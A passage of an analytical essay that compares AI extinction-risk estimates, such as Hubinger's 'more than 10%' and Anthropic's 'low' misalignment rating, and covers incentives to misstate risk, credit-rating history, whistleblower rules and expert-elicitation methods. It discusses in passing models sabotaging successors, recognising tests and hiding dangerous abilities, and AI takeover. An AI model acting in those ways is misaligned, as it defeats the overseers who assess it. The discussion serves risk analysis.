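Other colleagues backed Coxon without giving numbers. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. Marks was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

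In a more general reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and was building models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Dario Amodei went further on September 13, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes this remark and argues that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower progress, which he said did not mean halting training.

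By then the first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as a similar resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024. Lichtenberg warns against treating the view count as evidence, because a belief can spread by seeming popular whether or not it is true. The replies are better evidence, at least of what people inside the company think.

### What each person was estimating

The best-known figures differ in the event they describe, and most come without a period.

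| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Annihilation | None given |
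| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Existential catastrophe | None given |

Hinton gave the 30-year period in an interview with BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. If the risk is constant, 10% to 20% over 30 years is 0.35% to 0.74% a year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is 1.05% a year, which is more pessimistic, even though Hinton's figure sounds higher. Hinton has also said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that he states a lower figure because other people think the risk is smaller. Two people could therefore weigh the evidence identically and publish different numbers because only one of them defers to colleagues.

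Amodei's first range covers more than misalignment. The explainer *Experts are highly concerned* quotes him describing the event as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong". He was adding together model failures, misuse by people or governments, and conflict that AI might set off. Anthropic's misalignment rating concerns only model failures, so Amodei could think they account for a small share of his 25%.

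None of the figures in the table is explicitly conditional, so each includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the period. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and that it is the only way AI could kill everyone, they must put the chance of extinction once it exists at 20% or more to reach Hubinger's 10%.

LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess. He compares the risk with nuclear war, which has no agreed probability either. Hinton, who has given one of the most quoted estimates, agrees. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he describes people who estimate such probabilities as "just giving you their gut feeling".

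Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refuse to put a number on existential risk from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways of justifying such a number. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, but there is no such theory of AI takeover. The third way is personal judgment, and they argue that nobody can show that forecasters are good at judging events this rare and unprecedented. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. Their argument applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%, so a company that rates a catastrophic risk "low" needs some other support for that rating.

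Evidence for a risk estimate is easier to find for present models, because testers can see what a model fails to do and check what access it has. Nobody can run those tests on a superintelligence that may arrive in 2031. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to Hubinger's 10% and still think that Anthropic's rating is informative.

### One person with both views

Hubinger had assessed current models before. He and Daniel Ziegler were the internal reviewers of the October 2025 pilot sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues, which mainly covered Claude Opus 4. They had seen evidence that the public version left out. According to the report's summary, they endorsed its "very low" rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

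Hubinger's follow-up post shows that he held both views at once, because in it he called the risk from present models low in the same exchange in which he gave more than 10% for the decade. The review and his earlier post about extinction don't prove this by themselves, since more than ten months passed between them and he could have changed his mind.

Hubinger's two judgments don't contradict each other. A doctor can tell a heavy smoker that this year's scan is clear and that the habit will probably kill him, because the scan shows his present health and the prognosis assumes he keeps smoking. Hubinger could still be wrong about either judgment.

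### Taking the gap apart

To estimate how much of the gap between "more than 10%" and "low" the different questions can explain, we can start from 10% and see how far it falls when the question changes. Nobody can measure the gap exactly without a number for "low".

The period comes first. Anthropic's two Risk Reports of 2026 appeared six months apart. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years gives a chance per half-year of

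$$1 - 0.9^{1/20} \approx 0.0053$$

or about 1 in 190. That is a factor of 19 smaller, but hardly anyone would call a 1 in 190 chance of extinction by next spring "low".

Hubinger places most of the risk in systems that don't exist yet, so he doesn't think it is constant. Suppose the risk doubles every year and still adds up to 10% over the decade. The risk in the first six months is then about 1 in 23,000, and half of the ten-year risk falls in the final year. The doubling is only an assumption, but any path that starts low and rises steeply would also put little of the risk in the first six months.

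Hubinger's 10% also covers every developer, while Anthropic's rating covers only its own models. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the strongest it had released. Any danger from that model counts toward Hubinger's figure but not Anthropic's rating. If five developers contributed equally to the first half-year's risk, each one's share would be about 1 in 117,000.

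These three changes reduce 10% by a factor of more than 10,000 without anyone changing their beliefs about the risk. Two other differences should raise the company's estimate. First, Anthropic's definition of catastrophe includes harms well short of extinction, and including more outcomes can't lower the probability. Second, the August report measures expected harm, and even a 1 in 117,000 chance of killing everyone comes to about 68,000 expected deaths for one company in half a year.

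Anthropic counts sabotage by current models even if the disaster comes years later, so part of the risk in 2035 could belong in a rating published in 2026. If 1% of Hubinger's 10% came from sabotage by today's models, those models would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 23 times the 1 in 23,000 for the first half-year. To call the risk from present models low while giving 10% for the decade, he has to believe that today's models are very unlikely to corrupt later ones.

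Present models could also contribute to a catastrophe without sabotaging anything. A model that honestly helps its developer build a dangerous successor two years sooner may raise the probability of disaster a good deal, but that help is not misalignment. A reader who sees only the misalignment rating would miss this contribution, which fits more naturally under Anthropic's separate threat model for automated research.

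### What should happen to the ratings

Someone who holds both of Hubinger's views should expect the ratings to rise. On the doubling path, the chance of extinction in each half-year, given survival until then, is as follows.

| Half-year starting | Chance of extinction, all developers |
|---|---|
| Now | 1 in 23,000 |
| In 2 years | 1 in 5,900 |
| In 4 years | 1 in 1,500 |
| In 6 years | 1 in 370 |
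| In 8 years | 1 in 92 |
| In 9½ years | 1 in 33 |

Suppose a single body rated all developers together, using "very low" for risks up to 1 in 10,000 per half-year and "low" for risks up to 1 in 1,000. Its rating would start at "very low", rise to "low" after a year and a half, and have to be higher than "low" from the sixth year onwards.

A person can sensibly predict that their own ratings will rise, because each new rating concerns newer models and so estimates a different event. The same prediction would be a mistake for a fixed event. If Hubinger expected that next year he would give 15% for extinction by 2036, he should give 15% now.

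The risk might not rise gradually. Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and Marks spoke of the next few years. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the risk could go from "low" to extreme between one report and the next, and the last rating before a disaster would look much like earlier ones. So a run of "low" ratings is weak evidence against the 10%. They should be stronger evidence if they stay "low", with good support, after AI systems are doing most of the research, because the danger Hubinger describes should be visible in the models under review by then.

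If the ratings rise in time and every developer stops when its own rating gets too high, the disaster probably won't happen. A person who puts its probability above 10% must therefore think that something in this arrangement is fairly likely to fail. A rating could stay low when it shouldn't, a company could see a high rating and go ahead anyway, or the disaster could come from a developer that never made an honest assessment. Coxon's complaint about racing is about the last two. All three are possible even if Anthropic's August rating is correct.

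In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good reason to publish conditional estimates alongside overall ones. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 2% if developers slow down and 20% if they race, and thinks the two equally likely. The overall figure of 11% is a sound forecast, but it leaves out the most useful information, that racing is ten times as risky as slowing down. Anyone who hears Hubinger's figure could reasonably ask him for the two conditional estimates behind it.

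Amodei doesn't break down his 25% this way either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In the example's terms, Amodei would be assuming that the 2% is small without showing why. Hubinger's statement that there isn't yet a plan for aligning superintelligence is a reason to doubt that assumption.

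### Where people really disagree

None of the Anthropic employees who spoke up in September disputed the company's rating of its present models. Hubinger endorsed it, and Coxon's complaint was about where the companies were heading. This is an important difference from the space shuttle case, in which the engineers and managers Feynman described mostly disagreed about a vehicle that was already flying. There is little public evidence of a similar split at Anthropic over its current models.

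The pattern by rank at AI developers may also be the reverse of NASA's, where managers generally gave lower probabilities of failure than engineers did. Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, and he gave no figures. If he is right, the people who approve the ratings are not necessarily calmer about AI than the people who test the models.

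People outside the companies do disagree about the risk. Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon, but his main objection in September was that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over and nobody could switch it off, it would still have to kill every human being. He has never seen a convincing account of how it would. He also thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work.

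Accepting only this last part of the argument would greatly change someone's estimate of extinction. Suppose two people both give a 30% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI within a decade. If one thinks that losing control has a 40% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 1%, their estimates of extinction are 12% and 0.3%. They would probably still want many of the same safeguards, since both see a 30% chance of disaster.

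Marcus's objection also affects how much weight the employees' estimates deserve. Axios argues that it would be reckless not to take these estimates seriously, because the employees see models that the public hasn't seen. That access helps them judge how fast AI is improving and how well current methods of controlling it work, but it helps much less in judging whether a hostile superintelligence could wipe out humans on every continent. Hubinger's 10% depends on both kinds of judgment, so a reader might trust him on the first and still want to ask a biologist or a military planner about the second.

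Some critics dispute the earlier steps instead. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that when Hubinger talks about AI killing everyone, he really means agents driven by language models. In such an agent, an ordinary program repeatedly sends the model a description of its goal and current state. Hubinger says he is worried about what comes after these systems. The main question is whether agents of this kind can do the research that leads to superintelligence. The answer affects how soon the danger could arrive, and this is one of the few parts of the dispute that evidence about present models can help settle.

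### What readers hear in "low"

Most people encounter Anthropic's rating as one or two words, and even people who choose a word together can disagree about the probability it implies. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department colleague asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the colleague, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the others who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

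In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave more than 200 non-expert volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but readers took both to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly in line with what they already believed about climate change. Letting them consult the panel's definitions did not solve the problem.

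Putting the range in the sentence itself, next to the word, brought readers' answers closer to the official meanings. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages, and found the same pattern nearly everywhere. Adding the numbers also helped readers tell the terms apart. Anthropic's August announcement was a change from "very low" to "low", which is uninformative to a reader who can't distinguish the two.

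Adding words to a numerical probability may not help much. In *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words, numbers and combinations of the two in an experiment with about 1,200 people. Numbers and combinations communicated probabilities better than words alone, but combinations did no better than numbers alone.

In *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event. A "low" risk of catastrophe may therefore sound more probable than a "low" risk of a power cut. If both effects carry over to AI, many readers will take Anthropic's "low" to mean several per cent, which is probably far more than the company intends.

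Some readers could then take the company's rating and Hubinger's figure to be the same estimate, because "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale covers everything up to 33%, which would include a 12% chance that AI kills everyone. Other readers will take "low" to mean practically zero and conclude that somebody at Anthropic must be lying. Both groups would be comparing Hubinger's figure with a number they had made up themselves.

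Readers handle "less than 10%" better than "very unlikely", but the experiments don't show whether they also handle much smaller numbers well. This matters for a company that wants to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, because both fall in the lowest category on the climate panel's scale, which is anything under 1%.

People who repeat an estimate can also keep the number but change whose estimate it is or which outcome it covers. In a PBS interview on TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar restated Hubinger's figure as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which turned one employee's view into the company's. Axios reports Hinton's 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg's article for Fortune reports it as a chance of catastrophe.

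## Incentives to state a risk too low or too high

Dario Amodei approves Anthropic's Risk Reports and also runs the company, which sells the models they rate. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, he has also had to satisfy public shareholders. People with a stake in an estimate can bias it without noticing. An AI company gains if the public thinks AI is enormously powerful, even dangerously so, and also if customers think its own models are safe. We would therefore expect alarming statements about AI in general alongside reassuring ratings of particular models, which is roughly what Anthropic's people have published. But this pattern could also have an innocent explanation, which is that the statements and the ratings concern different systems.

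### Pressure towards a low rating

Release schedules first affect the staff who test models, by limiting their time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, whereas one tester of the older GPT-4 had been given six months. A shorter test can lower a risk rating even if everyone is honest. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it 99.8% of the time in six months and 15% of the time in five days. If they didn't find it, the company could truthfully report that it had looked and found nothing, whichever test it had run.

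Managers are under pressure to bring in revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that some of those agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If delaying a new model by a month reduced that month's revenue by a tenth, the company would lose about $560 million. That is a strong motive to rate the model's risk too low, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

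Competition adds to the motive. According to PBS (2026), Coxon said Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan depends on self-improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger named AI self-improvement as the source of his worry.

The belief that a rival would go ahead anyway may be a reason to accept a risk, but it is no reason to think the risk is smaller. A company could say without contradiction that the risk is high and that it is proceeding. Anthropic's policy attaches extra work to saying so. If the company finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must add an analysis of competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a record of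 its efforts to warn the public and bring about regulation. A hurried team would have less work if it chose a milder word. The policy also commits the company to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, which gives managers a reason to see rivals as close behind.

Legal liability can discourage companies both from stating a risk precisely and from understating it. If a company writes down a 1 in 50 chance of disaster and releases the model anyway, lawyers for the victims will quote the figure, so staff have a reason to prefer vague words. But a company that understates a risk can also be sued for misleading people. For the largest harms, lawsuits are a weak deterrent, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing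 $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 billion for the world and at most $1 billion for the shareholders. Insurance wouldn't close this gap. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A share offering should be a company's strongest reason to keep a risk rating down, and Anthropic's offering provides a rough test. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus. In August, with the offering pending, it raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". A company that cared only about its share price would presumably have left the rating unchanged, although "low" still sounds reassuring.

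Investors may not have cared much whether the stated risk was high or low. The investment manager Mark Malek said he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures, in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). This is reasonable for an investor, because if AI kills everyone, a portfolio will be worthless with or without Anthropic's shares. The risk is therefore no reason to pay less for them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Shareholders are more likely to press the company to move quickly. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts brutal earnings calls whenever a competitor pulls ahead.

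They would also care if a rating led the government to step in. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for the offering. A "high" rating would give officials a reason to use that power.

### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must describe the risks to investors before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in its prospectus (Form S-1), published on October 26. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

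The length of a risk-factor section is weak evidence of danger. Mills puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the second-longest, at 50,400, belongs to the quantum computing company Quantinuum. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company for omitting a material risk, but they rarely sue over excessive warnings.

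The prospectus and the August Risk Report cover much of the same ground.

| | Prospectus | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | Losses to shareholders | Catastrophic harm to the world |
| Estimate | None; harms "could" happen | "Low" for misalignment |
| Safeguards | Incomplete, and people have got round them before | Most or some of the harm is likely to be stopped |
| Ability to detect misalignment | May decline | Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes |

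The statements in the table don't contradict each other, because "could" is compatible with both 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million. An investor who wanted Anthropic's own estimate would have to look in the Risk Report, which gives it as a word rather than a number.

In its prospectus, Anthropic writes that people inside the company and elsewhere have raised "concerns" that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It doesn't state whether the company shares those concerns. Mowshowitz objects to this wording and thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot to sound like a normal company. Mills calls the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in IPO history. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic went further than other companies do but not as far as some of its own staff.

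Anthropic's lawyers had little room to understate the risk. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that if they did, a serving alignment lead would be on record contradicting the company. The site expected a "translation" of the danger into more ordinary business terms, and the filing contains a good deal of that. For example, it warns that safety measures might fall behind Anthropic's models, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted by Ortutay). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second prospectus addressed to the public, who bear the risk without having invested.

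Other developers offer less to compare. OpenAI said in June that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders cannot read the draft. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been public for two decades. Its annual report for 2024 listed regulatory scrutiny, litigation, security risks and ethical concerns among the ways AI could hurt its business. These are ordinary commercial risks, whereas DeepMind's safety framework covers severe harm on a large scale. Alphabet has the same split as Anthropic between what it tells investors and what its safety staff write about, with a milder document for investors.

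### Whether fear sells

Critics have long suspected AI companies of "fear marketing", which means exaggerating a product's danger to make it look powerful. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises this passage in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). A buyer might infer that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is also capable of routine business tasks. Frightening forecasts also attract press coverage, recruits who want to prevent the disaster, and invitations to advise lawmakers. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

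The charge that developers are trying to avoid regulation fits the record badly. In 2023, industry leaders argued that their own technology posed grave risks and needed tighter rules. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* called this position unusual. Critics reply that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business. That is possible, but it would mean the large companies wanted regulation rather than trying to avoid it.

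The fear also predates the AI companies' chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning in the 2000s that AI might destroy humanity, and his ideas had a following outside the companies. The blogger Sean Goedecke, for example, read Yudkowsky's million-word collection of essays, spent years on the forum LessWrong, and is still conflicted about the risk.

In a post reproduced by AfroTech, Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He described private fear, whereas we would expect calm private conversations if the companies had invented the fear for effect. He is only one witness, but a fairly disinterested one. The Next Web reports that he told Axios he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation because he left before his equity vested.

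Anthropic's prospectus can't show whether the company sincerely believes in existential risk, even though it was written under legal liability. That liability mostly punishes false reassurance, so a company that didn't believe in the risk at all could still include a sentence about it for protection.

Price replied to Nature that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. By that standard it hardly matters whether a company inflated 2% to 10%, because both are far above the limit. I think this works as an argument for paying attention, but it doesn't support any particular estimate. It can even do harm if people raise an estimate from 2% to 10% because extinction would be so bad, since they count the deaths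 twice when they then multiply that estimate by the number of deaths.

Selection can raise the estimates people hear even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose that, among 10,000 equally well-informed engineers, 5,000 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 4,000 at 5% and 1,000 at 30%. The average is 5.5%. Now suppose that 1% of the least worried group, 5% of the middle group and 30% of the most worried group go into safety research. These 550 people sincerely hold estimates that average about 18%. A journalist who asks only safety researchers will hear a figure more than three times the average for the profession.

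Companies' safety teams are also selected for less worry, because some of the most worried people refuse to work for an AI developer and others resign. Anthropic lost one of its more alarmed employees when Coxon left. Nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger, so readers can't simply adjust an insider's estimate up or down, and the estimate needs to be supported by the person's reasons.

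### Credit ratings before 2008

Nobody can yet measure how much incentives distort ratings of AI risk. Credit ratings are better for studying this effect, because they can be checked against thousands of securities that have either paid what they owed or defaulted.

Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely they are to default, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors paid for these ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that sell the bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could take its business to another. Moody's revenue from complex products such as mortgage securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

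Banks pooled thousands of home loans into a mortgage security and sold it in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, so the top one could be rated AAA even if many of the borrowers were risky. Banks then pooled lower slices from many of these securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those too, and the top slices were again rated AAA. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P gave an AAA-rated CDO a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. By S&P's own count, about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

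Ordinary mortgage securities did far better than the CDOs. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, 2018) found that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. Issuers paid for the ratings on both, so that alone can't explain why the CDOs did so much worse. The CDOs depended much more on an assumption about correlation, or how likely the loans were to go bad together.

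Imagine a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top slice that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has about a 1 in 50 million chance of losing money. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 23% chance of default in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top slice now has about a 1 in 14 chance of losing money. An honest analyst who ignored the slump would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three million. The reactor analysts made the same kind of error with the control rods, even though they weren't paid for each rating.

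*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, isolates the effect of incentives by comparing Moody's with S&P, which began charging issuers a few years later. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in larger fees.

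John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its own model justified, and that the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Until April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, one grade lower. Analysts departed from the model's output in the issuers' favour, which a bad correlation assumption in the model can't explain. But an AA security is also supposed to be very safe, so this leniency alone doesn't account for why more than a quarter defaulted.

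Incentives can also keep a bad assumption in use. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, told a House committee in 2008 that the firm had failed to adopt a better model for budgetary reasons. The analysts who built the old model may have been honest, but managers had less reason to replace it while it was bringing in business.

Anthropic's argument assumes that its models can't hide dangerous abilities. This assumption is comparable to one about correlation, because several of the argument's claims would fail together if it were false. Raters with no financial stake would be less tempted to believe it, but they still wouldn't know whether it was true.

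### Who gets to disagree

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, and said the equity had been about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

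Such terms distort the public record of estimates even if the company never enforces them. If former employees who put the risk at 30% have to stay silent and those who put it at 1% have nothing critical to say, outsiders will mostly hear from current employees. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it never tied them to vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing them.

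In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other processes have failed. They accepted that trade secrets should stay protected.

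Anthropic now grants part of this in its policy. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The company promises to protect staff who use this channel from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But the channel is for noncompliance, and an employee who thinks a risk rated "low" should be "medium" isn't reporting a breach, so that disagreement belongs in the internal feedback on the draft.

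After the dispute, OpenAI published its full policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have done so.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects some dissenters. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover posts on social media. Coxon worked on pretraining and published his warning on X, so he would probably have been excluded on both grounds. An employee who puts the chance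 of disaster at 1 in 200 would also have to argue that this danger is substantial.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. Anthropic's staff came under that law when the company sold shares, so an employee who believes the company has misled investors about its risks has a protection that didn't exist a year ago. The employee must still reasonably believe that the company committed fraud, and a sincere difference of opinion about a probability isn't fraud.

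### Lying and motivated reasoning

A deliberate misstatement is an estimate that its author doesn't believe. In motivated reasoning, the author believes the estimate but reached it by questioning unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Both produce errors that favour the author, so an auditor can't tell them apart by the direction of the errors.

Motivated reasoning can bias people's estimates even when they gain nothing from being wrong. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same file from a real lawsuit, assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and offered a bonus for accurately predicting the judge's award. The plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than the defendants did. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, the gap between the two sides'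 predictions was less than half as large, so most of the bias had arisen while they read.

To show that someone lied, an investigator needs evidence of what that person believed. Private messages sometimes supply it. In 2007 one S&P analyst wrote to another that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". What people do with their own money can be better evidence, because they have no audience to impress. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold their houses or at least put off buying. On average the managers did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively than people outside the business. They worked mostly for banks and investors, not rating agencies, but the result suggests that much of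 the industry believed its own claims about the housing market.

An investigator at an AI company could look for similar evidence. If staff wrote "medium" in private and the company published "low" with no new argument in between, that would point to deliberate misstatement. If staff believed "low" but had rerun only the tests with alarming results, that would point to motivated reasoning. So would higher estimates from colleagues who saw the same evidence but didn't know which release depended on the rating. To allow that comparison, a company would have to collect some estimates before anyone knew what was at stake, and keep the drafts.

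The public evidence about Anthropic doesn't suggest a deliberate misstatement. In August the company published a higher risk rating than it thought its own argument required, and Hubinger, who was willing to embarrass the company on the larger question, agreed that the risk from present models was low. Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because everyone who made or endorsed that judgment, including Hubinger, worked at Anthropic.

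## Methods for getting probabilities from experts

When there isn't enough data to calculate a risk, an organisation has to ask people to estimate it, and how it asks can change their answers. A junior engineer may repeat the figure a manager has just given. Someone who has read that others put a risk at 5% may start from 5% and not move far. Elicitation means collecting probability judgments under rules that limit these effects. Feynman's written poll at Marshall was an improvised version.

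### Three procedures

The mathematician Roger Cooke published one of the strictest procedures, the classical model, in 1991. An analyst first tests the experts and then gives more weight to those who did well:

1. The analyst writes seed questions, often ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. Each expert privately answers both the seed questions and the questions of real interest. For each one they give three numbers, which the truth has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below.
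3. The analyst scores the seed answers for calibration. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth falls below the lowest number about 5% of the time, between the lowest and the middle one about 45% of the time, and so on.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are, which depends on how narrow the ranges are.
5. The product of the two scores is the expert's weight, except that experts below a calibration cutoff get no weight at all. The analyst then combines the answers to the questions of interest using these weights.

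The calibration score comes from a standard statistical test. Let $s_i$ be the share of the $N$ true answers that landed in each of the four ranges, and $p_i$ the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The analyst computes

$$D = 2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

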